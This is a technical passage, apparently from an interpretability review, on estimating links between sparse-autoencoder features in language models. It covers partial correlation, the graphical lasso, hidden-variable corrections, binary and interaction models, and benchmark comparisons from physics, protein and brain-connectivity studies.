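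Gurnee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a method can predict a model's output better yet find directions with less causal influence on it. They compared the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, a linear map plus a constant, trained to match the model's own next-token predictions. The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens worst. But in tasks that require an intermediate step of reasoning, removing a direction found by the Jacobian lens changed the output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's direction for the same concept. On a prompt where the model works out "Mars" and then its color, the tuned lens showed "red" from an early layer on and mostly did not show "Mars".

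This comparison does not cleanly test Stein's result. The tuned lens predicts only the next token, while the Jacobian lens also averages effects on all later positions, and the two methods minimize or average different quantities. A predictor can also use anything in the activations that correlates with the answer, including information that reaches the output from other token positions. A regression-based feature graph has the same weakness, so low prediction error on new text is not evidence that its edges are causal.

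## Hidden causes, sparse activations and interactions

A regression or a precision matrix can control only for variables the researcher recorded, so it can't fully correct for hidden causes such as information from other token positions. Activations also don't fit the linear Gaussian model, because SAE features are zero on almost every token and some features respond only to combinations of others.

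### Leaving out a variable joins its neighbors

Suppose a researcher records the features in a set $O$ and misses the variables in a set $H$. The covariances among the recorded features are the same as before, but their inverse changes. By the block identity that gave the formula for partial correlations,

$$\Sigma_{OO}^{-1} = \Theta_{OO} - \Theta_{OH}\,\Theta_{HH}^{-1}\,\Theta_{HO},$$

where $\Theta$ is the precision matrix of all the variables together. With a single hidden variable $h$, the new entry for features $i$ and $j$ is

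$$\Theta_{ij} - \frac{\Theta_{ih}\Theta_{jh}}{\Theta_{hh}}.$$

The second term is nonzero whenever both features have a link to $h$. Leaving out $h$ therefore links every pair of its neighbors, unless the second term cancels an existing entry.

It always cancels when $h$ is a common effect that acts on nothing in the set, so omitting such an effect is harmless, unlike omitting a common cause. In the earlier example where $a$ and $b$ are independent causes of $c$, the precision matrix has $\Theta_{ab}=1$. Without $c$, the entry becomes $1-(-1)(-1)/1 = 0$, and the false edge disappears.

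How much a hidden cause distorts partial correlations depends on how many features it affects. Let $z$ be the topic of a document, with variance 1, and let each of $m$ features equal $z$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Every pair of features then has a marginal correlation of 0.5. If $z$ is in the set, all partial correlations between the features are zero. If it isn't, each pair has a partial correlation of $1/m$ given the other features, which is 0.1 for 10 features and 0.01 for 100. The correlation shrinks because the average of the other features approximates $z$, and with 98 of them it is almost equal to $z$. Partial correlation can therefore remove most of the effect of an unrecorded hidden cause that affects many features. But if a hidden cause affects only two features, their partial correlation stays at 0.5 however many other features are in the set.

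Regressing later features on earlier ones gives a similar result. If a later feature also equals $z$ plus noise, regressing it on the $m$ earlier features gives each of them a coefficient of $1/(m+1)$, although none of them influences it.

A language model has many candidates for $z$. A document about Texas activates features for cities, oil and football on many tokens. Some features depend on a token's position in the text. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and one copied word can drive several features at the current position. A graph of MLP features omits the attention heads.

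SAE graphs also omit the reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reproduce. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Such an SAE can still leave up to 15% of the variance unexplained, and later layers receive the full activation vector, including the error.

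Some of these causes are easy to add to a regression. A token's position is known exactly, and the reconstruction error is the difference between two vectors the researcher already has. Researchers can also turn part of the error into features. Shen, Cai and colleagues (*When Trees Are Not Enough*, 2026) look for directions that persist in the error whenever certain related features are active, and train a new feature for each direction that no existing feature matches. For attention heads, Li and colleagues subtract the effect of the residual stream's size. Topics and copied words are harder to add, because nobody has a complete list of them.

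### Estimating links when some causes are hidden

*Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky, 2012) turns the block formula into an estimator. It writes the precision matrix of the recorded features as $S-Q$. The matrix $S=\Theta_{OO}$ contains the links that would remain if the hidden variables were also fixed, and $Q$ contains the changes caused by leaving them out. The rank of $Q$, its number of linearly independent columns, is at most the number of hidden variables. In the topic example, $S$ is the identity matrix and every entry of $Q$ is $1/(m+1)$, so $Q$ has rank one.

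They choose $S$ and $Q$ to minimize

$$-\log\det(S-Q) + \operatorname{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma(S-Q)\big) + \lambda\Big(\gamma\sum_{i,j}|S_{ij}| + \operatorname{tr}Q\Big),$$

where $S-Q$ must be positive definite and $Q$ can't have negative eigenvalues. The first two terms are the measure of fit from the graphical lasso. The penalty on $S$ sets many of its entries to zero. The trace of $Q$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalizing it sets many eigenvalues to zero and keeps the rank low. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two penalties.

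The method assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian, that each feature has few neighbors in $S$, and that the effects of the hidden variables spread over many features. The last condition excludes a hidden variable that affects only two features. In that case $Q$ has nonzero entries only for those two, so it is both sparse and low-rank, and a direct link between them would fit the data equally well. *Discussion* (2012), a published comment on the method, calls this an obvious identifiability problem. Even when the split between $S$ and $Q$ is unique, it does not identify the hidden variables, because infinitely many sets of them produce the same $Q$.

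These assumptions hold reasonably well for a topic that affects thousands of features, but not for a word that an attention head copies into two or three features. $S$ is also still a precision matrix, so it contains false edges between features that share a recorded effect.

*Thresholded Graphical Lasso Adjusts for Latent Variables* (Wang and Allen, 2021) proposes a much simpler method, which fits the graphical lasso with a small penalty and then sets every entry below a cutoff to zero. The method assumes that hidden variables create many weak links, while the real links are strong. With 100 features and one topic, for example, any cutoff above 0.01 removes all the false links from the exact partial correlations. Raising the penalty instead would not have the same result, because a heavy penalty shrinks the real links and can introduce false ones.

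Their proof allows $Q$ to have any rank, but it assumes that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix without the hidden effects lie within fixed bounds, that every real link exceeds a minimum strength, and that the hidden variables change each covariance by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\log n/L}$, for $n$ features and $L$ tokens. Wang and Allen concede that nobody can check the last assumption in practice. It also suits neural networks poorly, because the limit shrinks as the researcher collects more text, while the influence of a topic does not. For 16,384 features and a million tokens, $\sqrt{\log n/L}$ is about 0.003, whereas the topic in the example changes every covariance by 1. Thresholding can still work there, so the condition is stricter than necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

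Wang and Allen also report that their method needs fewer samples, on the order of $s\log n$ for a graph with $s$ links, compared with $n$ for the method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. However, a connected graph has at least $n-1$ links, so thresholding needs fewer samples only if most features have no links.

In simulations with 30 recorded and 20 hidden variables, thresholding recovered the links more accurately than the sparse-plus-low-rank method in nearly every setting, including some where $Q$ did not have low rank. The basic setup suits thresholding because each hidden variable has a weak link to every recorded one. Accuracy fell when Wang and Allen added hidden variables or strengthened their links. On recordings of 227 mouse neurons, 32% of the edges from thresholding joined neurons that prefer the same visual angle, compared with 29% for the sparse-plus-low-rank method and 18%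 for the plain graphical lasso. However, neurons with the same preference may simply share an input.

### Correlations between rare features

Suppose two features each fire on 1 in 1,000 tokens, so in a million tokens each is on 1,000 times. If they are independent, they should coincide on about one token. Counting each feature as simply on or off gives these correlations:

| Tokens on which both fire | Compared with chance | Pearson correlation |
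|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never together | −0.001 |
| 1 | As expected | 0 |
| 10 | 10 times as often | 0.009 |
| 100 | 100 times as often | 0.10 |
| 500 | 500 times as often | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | Always together | 1 |

For features this rare, the correlation is almost exactly the fraction of activations that they share. A cutoff of 0.3 keeps a pair only if the two features are active together on more than 300 tokens, so it discards pairs that are active together a hundred times as often as chance predicts.

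Negative dependence is nearly undetectable at these rates. Even a million tokens are too few to establish that two features exclude each other, because if the features were independent, about 37% of samples of this size would still contain no token on which both were active.

Unequal firing rates also limit the correlation. Suppose a "Dallas" feature fires on 1 in 1,000 tokens, a broad "place name" feature fires on 1 in 10, and "place name" is on whenever "Dallas" is. Their on-off correlation is only 0.095, the highest possible at those rates. Researchers who study hierarchies of features often check directly whether a narrow feature ever fires without the broad one. *Tree SAE* (2026) found that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a real relation. In one case, a narrow feature passed the test perfectly because the broad feature had a weak, spurious activation on the same tokens.

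Activation strength is another problem. Suppose two features each fire at a strength of 1 on 999 tokens, never together, and both fire at 100 on one other token. That single token gives them a correlation of 0.91.

### Competition, copies and splits

A ReLU SAE keeps every feature with a positive score, but a TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so a feature with a positive score can still be set to zero when others score higher. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this rank interference.

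With many features, the competition has a tiny average effect on marginal correlations. If exactly $k$ of $d$ features are on for each token and all features fire equally often, the average on-off correlation between two features is $-1/(d-1)$. That is −0.11 for 10 features and −0.00003 for 33,000. The competition matters most for features that tend to score highly on the same tokens.

Because the number of active features is always $k$, the on-off values of any two features have a partial correlation of −1 given all the others, even if the underlying scores are independent. The two values add up to $k$ minus the sum of the others, so once the others are fixed, any rise in one means an equal fall in the other. The constraint also means that the precision matrix of the on-off values doesn't exist. Using activation strengths instead reduces the problem, because their sum varies from token to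 token.

Duplicated features cause a different kind of instability, because the regression coefficients of near copies have large standard errors. SAE dictionaries do contain near copies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) measured the overlap between related features in SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO. Overlap is the number of inputs on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. The overlap with the closest related feature was above 0.5 for about 1,700 features in CLIP and about 700 in DINO.

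Feature splitting can have the same effect without any exact copies. A larger dictionary often has several narrow features for one broad concept. Suppose a broad "Texas" feature is on exactly when either "Texas politics" or "Texas geography" is on, and those two are never on together. The broad feature is then the sum of the two narrow ones. If a later feature rises by 1 on every Texas token, a regression can fit it equally well with a coefficient of 1 on the broad feature and 0 on the narrow ones, 0 on the broad feature and 1 on each narrow one, or any mixture of the two.

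If the broad feature also fires alone on a few tokens, those tokens determine its estimated coefficient. Suppose it fires on 1,000 tokens and is alone on 10 of them, and the later feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient then has a standard error of about 0.32, as if the researcher had observed the broad feature 10 times instead of 1,000. Without the narrow features in the regression, it would be 0.03.

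In feature absorption, a broad feature stops firing where a narrow one fires instead. If "Dallas" absorbs "place name", then "place name" is off on the word "Dallas", and the direction of "Dallas" includes part of the direction of "place name". This gives the two features a slightly negative correlation. A regression will attribute to "Dallas" effects that any place name would have.

Shen and colleagues respond to splitting and redundancy by testing sets of related features together instead of one pair at a time. For each narrow feature, their method finds the complete set of broader features that best matches its contribution to the activation vector. The narrow feature must then improve the reconstruction beyond what that set achieves. The links in their graph run from broad to specific concepts, so they don't represent influence inside the network. But a researcher who regresses later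 features on earlier ones could similarly estimate the combined effect of a group of overlapping features.

The graph also depends on the choice of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that the similarities between features change with the type of SAE and how sparse it is. The graph's nodes can also change with the random seed used in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained nine SAEs on the same layer of a small language model, changing only the seed, and found that about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

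### Ranks and hidden scores

Replacing activations with their ranks keeps the single extreme token from dominating the correlation. Each feature's largest value is then only one place above its second largest, and the correlation falls from 0.91 to about zero.

*The Nonparanormal* (2009) builds a graphical model on this idea. It assumes that some increasing function of each variable would make all of them jointly Gaussian. Nobody needs to know the functions, because increasing functions don't change ranks. Liu, Han and colleagues (2012), in *The Nonparanormal SKEPTIC*, compute a rank correlation for each pair, either Spearman's $\rho$ or Kendall's $\tau$, and convert it into the Pearson correlation of the underlying Gaussian variables:

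$$r = 2\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{6}\rho\big) \quad\text{or}\quad r = \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\tau\big).$$

The results replace ordinary correlations as the input to the graphical lasso. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimates improve with sample size at the best rate possible for Gaussian data, and recommended the method as a safe replacement even when the data are Gaussian.

*A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (2024) points out that the conversion assumes continuous variables. If a feature is zero on 99.9% of tokens, no increasing function can make its distribution Gaussian, because the tied zeros stay tied. Biologists face the same problem when measurements of genes or microbes are mostly zero. *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types* (2018) treats each zero as a hidden continuous value that fell below a cutoff, and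 derives new formulas for converting Kendall's $\tau$ to the correlations between the hidden values.

This closely resembles how a ReLU feature works, but an SAE's hidden values don't have to be inferred, because the encoder computes them as the scores $W_{\text{enc}}h+b$ before the nonlinearity. Correlating these scores directly is difficult for another reason, which is that their covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more features than activation dimensions. For example, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with 33,024 features on activation vectors with 768 dimensions. All 33,024 scores are linear functions of the same 768 numbers, so their covariance matrix has a rank of at most 768. The nonlinearity keeps the features themselves from being exactly collinear, but it also makes them awkward for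 Gaussian methods.

Another family of models from biology, called "hurdle" models, separately describes whether a variable is zero and how large it is when it isn't. *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression* (2016) uses such a model to draw undirected graphs. In *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data*, Yu, Drton and Shojaie (2020) proved that a directed version can identify each edge's direction under a weak assumption, which is generally impossible with Gaussian data. In a neural network, the order of the layers already determines the direction, so hurdle models are mainly attractive because they better describe features that are mostly zero.

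### Binary models

It is also possible to ignore the strengths and model only which features are on. Bhalla and colleagues set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is on and −1 if it is off, and fit an Ising model with a separate coupling $J_{ij}$ for each pair:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires, so the couplings don't have to. This repairs the dependence of Pearson correlation on firing rates. The two features above that coincide on 10 tokens instead of one have a correlation of 0.009, but their odds ratio is about 10: the odds that one fires are 10 times higher when the other does. If both features were on half the time, the same odds ratio would give a correlation of 0.52. With only these two features in the model, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of the odds ratio, or 0.58, in both cases. (*Closure-Validated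 Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) avoids unequal rates by splitting each attention head's signal at its median.)

Researchers can estimate the couplings one feature at a time, by using all the other features to predict whether that feature is on. This is the nodewise lasso with logistic regression in place of linear regression, as in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2010).

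Bhalla and colleagues compared the couplings with four other measures on nine SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colors, days of the week and temperature. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does. Pearson correlation and the cosine between decoder directions failed to separate them. Features for different days rarely fire on the same token, which produces strongly negative couplings but almost no Pearson correlation. This test was small, but on a full SAE the method also recovered known groups, including temperature and colors, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

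Bhalla and colleagues describe the couplings as direct interactions, but they are direct only in the sense of conditional dependence. All the features came from one layer, so none of them could act on another. The couplings condition only on the recorded features, so a topic not recorded among them still creates false couplings. A coupling between two features that each fire on 1 in 1,000 tokens may be estimated from only a handful of tokens on which both fire.

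### What the inverse covariance means for binary variables

Inverting a covariance matrix takes less computation than fitting an Ising model, and Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, proved that both give the same graph in some cases. If binary variables follow an Ising model on a tree, the entry of the inverse covariance matrix is zero for every pair without an edge. The same is true of any graph that can be built by adding one fully connected group at a time, where each new group shares at most one variable with the graph so far. On these graphs, the graphical lasso works for binary data too, under its usual conditions.

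For most other graphs, the inverse covariance matrix has nonzero entries for some pairs of variables with no edge between them. Loh and Wainwright give the example of four variables in a ring, each with edges only to its two neighbors. The inverse has no zeros, even for opposite variables.

In a ring like this, the errors arise because the features are on and off at unequal rates. Suppose each of the four features is on for about 1 in 750 tokens, and each link multiplies the odds by 100. The partial correlations are then 0.14 for the four linked pairs and 0.04 for the two opposite pairs, which have no link. If each feature were on half the time, with links of the same strength, the partial correlations for the opposite pairs would be exactly zero. Partial correlation is therefore poorly suited to sparse features, although a cutoff of 0.1 would still give the right graph here.

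Loh and Wainwright add products of variables to the list before inverting the covariance matrix. If the variables around the ring are $x_1$ to $x_4$, adding the product $x_1x_3$ makes the entry for $x_2$ and $x_4$ exactly zero. The entry for $x_1$ and $x_3$ is still nonzero, even though no edge connects them. Choosing the right products generally requires knowing the graph in advance. Loh and Wainwright also prove that, in any graph, a variable's neighbors can be identified by regressing it on the other variables and on all products of up to $d$ of them, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbors a variable can have. With 16,384 features, there are about 134 million products of pairs alone.

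### Products and gates

Products also matter because networks can compute them. Attention multiplies the information at another position by a weight that depends on both positions, and the MLP layers of many current models multiply two signals.

Let $y=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero. Then

$$\operatorname{cov}(y,x_1) = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2x_2] = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0,$$

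and the same holds for $x_2$. The covariance matrix of the three variables is diagonal, and so is its inverse. Every marginal correlation, partial correlation and linear regression coefficient is zero, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine $y$ completely. More data doesn't help. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is nonzero on almost every token but averages zero.

Correlation and partial correlation can both miss a feature that gates another. Let $y=gx$, where the gate $g$ is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, and $x$ is an independent signal with mean zero. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ is 0.71, but the correlation between $g$ and $y$ is zero, and so is their partial correlation given $x$. A graph built from these correlations would connect $x$ to $y$ but leave out the connection from $g$, even though $g$ determines whether the signal reaches $y$.

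SAE features are never negative, so their means are above zero, and the product of two independent features is correlated with each of them. The regression coefficient of $y=x_1x_2$ on $x_1$ is then the mean of $x_2$. If both inputs are on-off features that fire on 1 in 1,000 tokens, that coefficient is 0.001, even though the effect of $x_1$ is 1 whenever $x_2$ is on. The correlation between $y$ and $x_1$ is 0.03, below any usual cutoff.

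Some combinations are easier to detect. In *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, Lynn (2025) measured how well a logistic model without interaction terms describes an output that depends on two random binary inputs. The model captured "and" and "or" almost exactly. For "exclusive or", where the output is on when exactly one input is on, each input alone gave no information about the output, so no pairwise measure could have found the link. Lynn also found that most of the variability in the activity of recorded brain cells can be explained without interactions between inputs, but this may not hold for transformers, which multiply activations together.

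### Triples of features in Pythia-160M

In September 2026, Droste and colleagues searched the small language model Pythia-160M for features that act in combination. They looked for triples in which a "state" feature $s$ in the residual stream and an "update" feature $u$ in the output of the next MLP layer together predict a "target" feature $t$ in the residual stream after that layer. They used SAEs on the residual stream after layers 7 and 8 and on the output of layer 8's MLP.

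From 20 million tokens they computed an interaction score for each candidate,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[t]}{\operatorname{std}(t)},$$

where conditioning on a feature means averaging over tokens where it is on. If $s$ and $u$ fire independently and their effects simply add up, the score is zero. After filtering, 262,735 triples remained. Droste and colleagues then removed $u$'s contribution on tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active. In 38,125 triples, or 14.5%, the average activation of the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

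They compared these strong effects with the cosines between the features' decoder directions, which researchers often use to match features across layers. The cosine between $s$ and $t$ and the one between $u$ and $t$ were both below 0.7 in 88.0% of the strong triples, and both below 0.4 in 62.1%. A high cosine was still informative, since 70.2% of the triples where $u$ and $t$ had a cosine of at least 0.7 had strong effects.

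The result was weaker in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked triples out of 231,198. Of the 12,139 with strong effects, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4. Taking the 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between $u$ and $t$ would have found 68.2% of the strong ones.

These percentages concern decoder geometry. Droste and colleagues did not test whether a graph of activation correlations would have missed the same triples. They also could not have counted effects that do not show up in the activations, because they used activation statistics to choose which triples to test.

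Decoder cosine is a weak baseline even among predictions made from weights. The stream after layer 8 is the sum of the earlier stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Removing $u$ therefore lowers the target's score, before the SAE's selection step, by the activation of $u$ times the virtual weight $e_t\cdot d_u$. The cosine replaces the target's encoder vector $e_t$ with its decoder direction and ignores how active $u$ is. Using virtual weights and activations might have identified many more of the strong effects.

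In the same sum, the contributions of $s$ and $u$ to the target's score add, so the effect of $u$ can depend on $s$ only through the selection step. If the target needs a score of 1.5 to make the top 100, and $s$ and $u$ each contribute 1, it fires only when both are on. This is the "and" case rather than the product of two zero-mean signals, and it usually leaves some trace in pairwise measures.

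A small change in a rarely active feature can also meet the two-standard-deviation criterion. A feature with an activation of 1 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.03 over all tokens. If Droste and colleagues computed the standard deviation over all tokens, a drop from 1 to 0.93 counts as a strong effect.

A strong effect doesn't establish an interaction either, because an update feature that raises the target by the same amount with or without $s$ would also pass the test. The interaction score doesn't rule this out, because it can be far from zero when $s$ and $u$ fire together, even if their effects only add up. They probably fire together often, since in a separate check, removing $s$ changed $u$ by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs.

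A direct test of interaction needs four runs, with each of $s$ and $u$ either present or removed:

$$t_{\text{both}} - t_{s\text{ only}} - t_{u\text{ only}} + t_{\text{neither}}.$$

This is zero if the two effects are additive, and it equals $x_1x_2$ for a product. Since removing $s$ can change $u$, the researcher has to hold $u$ at its recorded value in the run that removes only $s$. Droste and colleagues already ran the cases with both features present and with only $u$ removed, so the full test would take two more runs per token.

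## Tests where the true connections are known

Physicists, biologists and brain researchers have compared marginal and partial correlation on systems whose true connections they know. Partial correlation usually identified the connections more accurately, often by a wide margin. In the clearest cases, this was partly because influence runs both ways along every connection, so the precision matrix has no false links from common effects. In a feed-forward network, influence runs only one way, so the precision matrix can contain such links.

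### Springs and circuits

Das, Sampson and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretation of the Precision Matrix and Its Application*, simulated three physical systems and tried to recover their connections from the recorded motion or voltage. They compared marginal correlation, the plain inverse of the sample covariance matrix, and the graphical lasso. They supplied the true number of connections, so each method only had to rank the pairs correctly.

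| System | Samples | Error, correlation | Error, inverse covariance | Error, graphical lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 masses in a row, joined by springs | 50,000 | 16% | 53% | 0% |
| Electrical circuit, 10 nodes in a tree | 282 | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| Electrical circuit, 24 nodes in a mesh | 2,000 | 40% | 11% | 0% |

The precision matrix suits these systems because of their physics. In a row of masses between two walls, each spring stores energy in proportion to the square of its stretch. At a fixed temperature $T$, the probability of a set of displacements is

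$$p(x) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{k}{2T}\Big[x_1^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{49}(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2 + x_{50}^2\Big]\Big),$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the springs. This is a Gaussian distribution, and the product $x_ix_j$ appears in it only if a spring joins masses $i$ and $j$. The precision matrix is therefore the wiring diagram multiplied by a constant.

Even with exact covariances, choosing the pairs with the strongest correlations does not recover all the links in this chain of 50 masses. Masses near a wall move less and correlate less with their neighbors. The first two masses are linked and have a correlation of 0.70, while two unlinked masses near the middle, with one mass between them, have a correlation of 0.92. The 49 strongest correlations include 12 such unlinked pairs and miss the six links nearest each wall. The true matrix has 148 nonzero entries, two for each link and 50 on the diagonal,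 so missing 12 links means missing 24 entries, or 16%. This matches the error that Das and colleagues measured, so more data would not have helped.

The plain inverse failed because of sampling error. The 50,000 samples cover only about 11 cycles of the slowest vibration, so they contain far less information than 50,000 independent samples would.

The tree circuit has two hubs, each wired to four outer nodes and to the other hub, and one of the hubs is grounded. The ungrounded hub has a correlation of 0.75 with each of its outer nodes. Those outer nodes have a correlation of 0.56 with one another, although no wire joins them. The grounded hub has a correlation of only 0.45 with each of the five nodes wired to it. Ranking pairs by correlation therefore puts six pairs that are not wired together ahead of five that are.

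If the covariances are exact, partial correlation ranks all nine wires above the 36 unconnected pairs, but the wire between the hubs has a partial correlation of only 0.15. Successive samples in this simulation have a correlation of 0.67, so the standard error with 282 samples is about 0.10. At least one unconnected pair will probably exceed 0.15 by chance. An error of 7% corresponds to one missed wire.

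The graphical lasso's perfect scores are a best case. Das and colleagues used a different penalty for each system, and a researcher who didn't know the true connections would have to choose the penalty and the number of connections. However, the error rates stayed about the same when they replaced Gaussian noise with Poisson or uniform noise.

### Residues that touch in a protein

Biologists faced the same problem with proteins, where they can check their answers against experimentally determined structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a compact shape. If two residues touch, a mutation in one can favor a compensating mutation in the other, so researchers line up thousands of related sequences and look for positions that vary together. But if residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C can also vary together without touching.

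Weigt, White and colleagues introduced direct coupling analysis in 2009 to separate the two cases. It fits a model with a coupling for every pair of positions, like the Ising model, except that each position can hold any amino acid instead of only two values. A faster version from 2011 computes the couplings by inverting a covariance matrix. PSICOV, which Jones, Buchan and colleagues published in 2012, uses the graphical lasso instead.

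Jones and colleagues tested PSICOV on 150 protein families. For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L/5$ highest-ranked pairs among residues more than 23 positions apart in the chain. In 118 of the families, at least half of these pairs were real contacts. On average, PSICOV was substantially more precise than the best method based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the residue at one position reduces uncertainty about the residue at another.

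Contact between two residues in a protein is mutual, so a model with one symmetric coupling per pair suits it. Shared ancestry is still a common cause of correlations between positions, because related species inherit the same residues at many of them. PSICOV removes part of this background by subtracting each position's average level of coupling.

### Simulated brain scans

The best-known comparison in brain imaging is *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (Smith and colleagues, 2011). It uses 28 simulations of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow. The simulations have different networks and flaws in the data. Each simulated region influences others through known connections, and a model of blood flow turns its activity into a slow, noisy signal. *A Multiscale Spatiotemporal Causal Mapping Algorithm for Revealing Neural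 Network Mechanisms* reports that the networks range from 5 to 50 regions, with 50 virtual subjects per simulation. A typical session lasts 10 minutes with one image every three seconds, which gives 200 samples.

The main score, "c-sensitivity", is the percentage of true connections whose estimated strength exceeds that of 95% of the absent ones. Partial correlation, regularized inverse covariance and several methods that search for directed graphs were among the most sensitive on good data, and full correlation did fairly well. Methods that infer influence from time delays did very poorly. The direction of a connection was harder to estimate than its presence. The FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page provides the simulated data and true networks, so others have reused them widely.

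The 28 simulations were an easy test for full correlation, however. Lin, Krishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Differential covariance*, reran them with longer recordings and less noise, and found that their own method, designed to remove false connections, did about as well on average as the best existing methods. They explain that most of the networks have only five regions and produce few false connections of the kinds their method removes.

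The flaw that did the most damage was a poor choice of regions. When a recorded region mixed signals from several true sources, the estimates became much worse. A small example shows why no choice between marginal and partial correlation can repair this. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent sources with variance 1, and suppose the recorded regions are

$$r_1 = 0.8s_1 + 0.2s_2, \qquad r_2 = 0.2s_1 + 0.8s_2.$$

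Their correlation is $0.32/0.68 = 0.47$. With no other regions in the set, the partial correlation is also 0.47, although neither source influences the other.

A neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts is a mixed region in this sense, and so is an SAE feature that has absorbed part of another. The choice between neurons and SAE features as units, which is disputed, may therefore affect a feature graph more than the choice of estimator.

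### Larger networks and hidden inputs

Lin and colleagues also simulated a harder network, in which 50 recorded nodes received input from one another and from 10 hidden nodes with broad connections. Marginal correlation linked nodes that shared an input and nodes connected only through other nodes. The precision matrix and its penalized version still contained false links caused by the hidden nodes.

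In a more realistic simulation of brain cells, the precision matrix also linked cells that shared a recorded input, which partial correlation should handle. One likely reason is that a brain cell's activity depends on the past. Suppose node 1 acts on nodes 2 and 3 with a strength of 0.5, each node's activity decays at a rate of 1, and all three receive independent noise of equal strength:

$$\dot V_1 = -V_1 + u_1, \qquad \dot V_2 = -V_2 + 0.5V_1 + u_2, \qquad \dot V_3 = -V_3 + 0.5V_1 + u_3.$$

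Nodes 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.11. Regressing out node 1's current value lowers it only to 0.06, because both nodes also depend on node 1's earlier values. In a transformer, unrecorded values at earlier token positions can have the same effect.

Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, simulated 50 networks, each with 100 nodes and 886 directed connections, using the linear model $x = Wx + \varepsilon$ with added measurement noise. Each session had 250 samples. They scored each method by how well its estimated weights correlated with the true ones. Graphical lasso was especially accurate. Marginal correlation gave similar results across sessions but included many indirect links. Unpenalized partial correlation was closer to the truth on average but varied too much between sessions.

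This design makes the test easier for partial correlation. Connected nodes always influence each other in both directions, and with about nine inputs per node, a typical weight is roughly 0.07. Before measurement noise, and with unit variance for $\varepsilon$, the direct effects between two nodes contribute about 0.14 to their entry in the precision matrix, while each node they both influence contributes only about 0.005. If two features drive hundreds of the same later features, these small contributions could add up to more than the direct effects.

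Peterson and colleagues chose the penalty by how well the estimated network predicted held-out data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that choosing it this way can produce false edges. The score Peterson and colleagues used doesn't penalize false edges much if their weights are small, but a graph that draws every nonzero entry would include them.

### The calcium-imaging challenge

Calcium imaging uses a microscope to record the light that active neurons emit, often from thousands of cells at once. The organizers of the Connectomics Challenge simulated such recordings from networks of 1,000 neurons and asked entrants to rank all pairs of neurons by how likely they were to be connected. The networks contained about 1.5% of the possible directed connections, and each recording had 179,500 time points. *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (Sutera,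 Joly and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning entry, which ranked pairs by partial correlation.

The table gives averages over the four main networks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen absent one, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is roughly the average share of true connections among the top-ranked pairs as the list grows, and random guessing gives about 0.015.

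| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, unfiltered recordings | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Pearson correlation, filtered | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Partial correlation, filtered | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Same, using 800 of 1,000 principal components | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Same, averaged over filter settings | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Full challenge entry | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Partial correlation had about twice the AUPRC of Pearson correlation on filtered data, but without filtering it did worse than filtered Pearson correlation. The filters smooth the signal, take the change from one time point to the next, discard small changes, and give less weight to moments when much of the network is active. This last step reduces the influence of a common cause, though it improved the scores only slightly.

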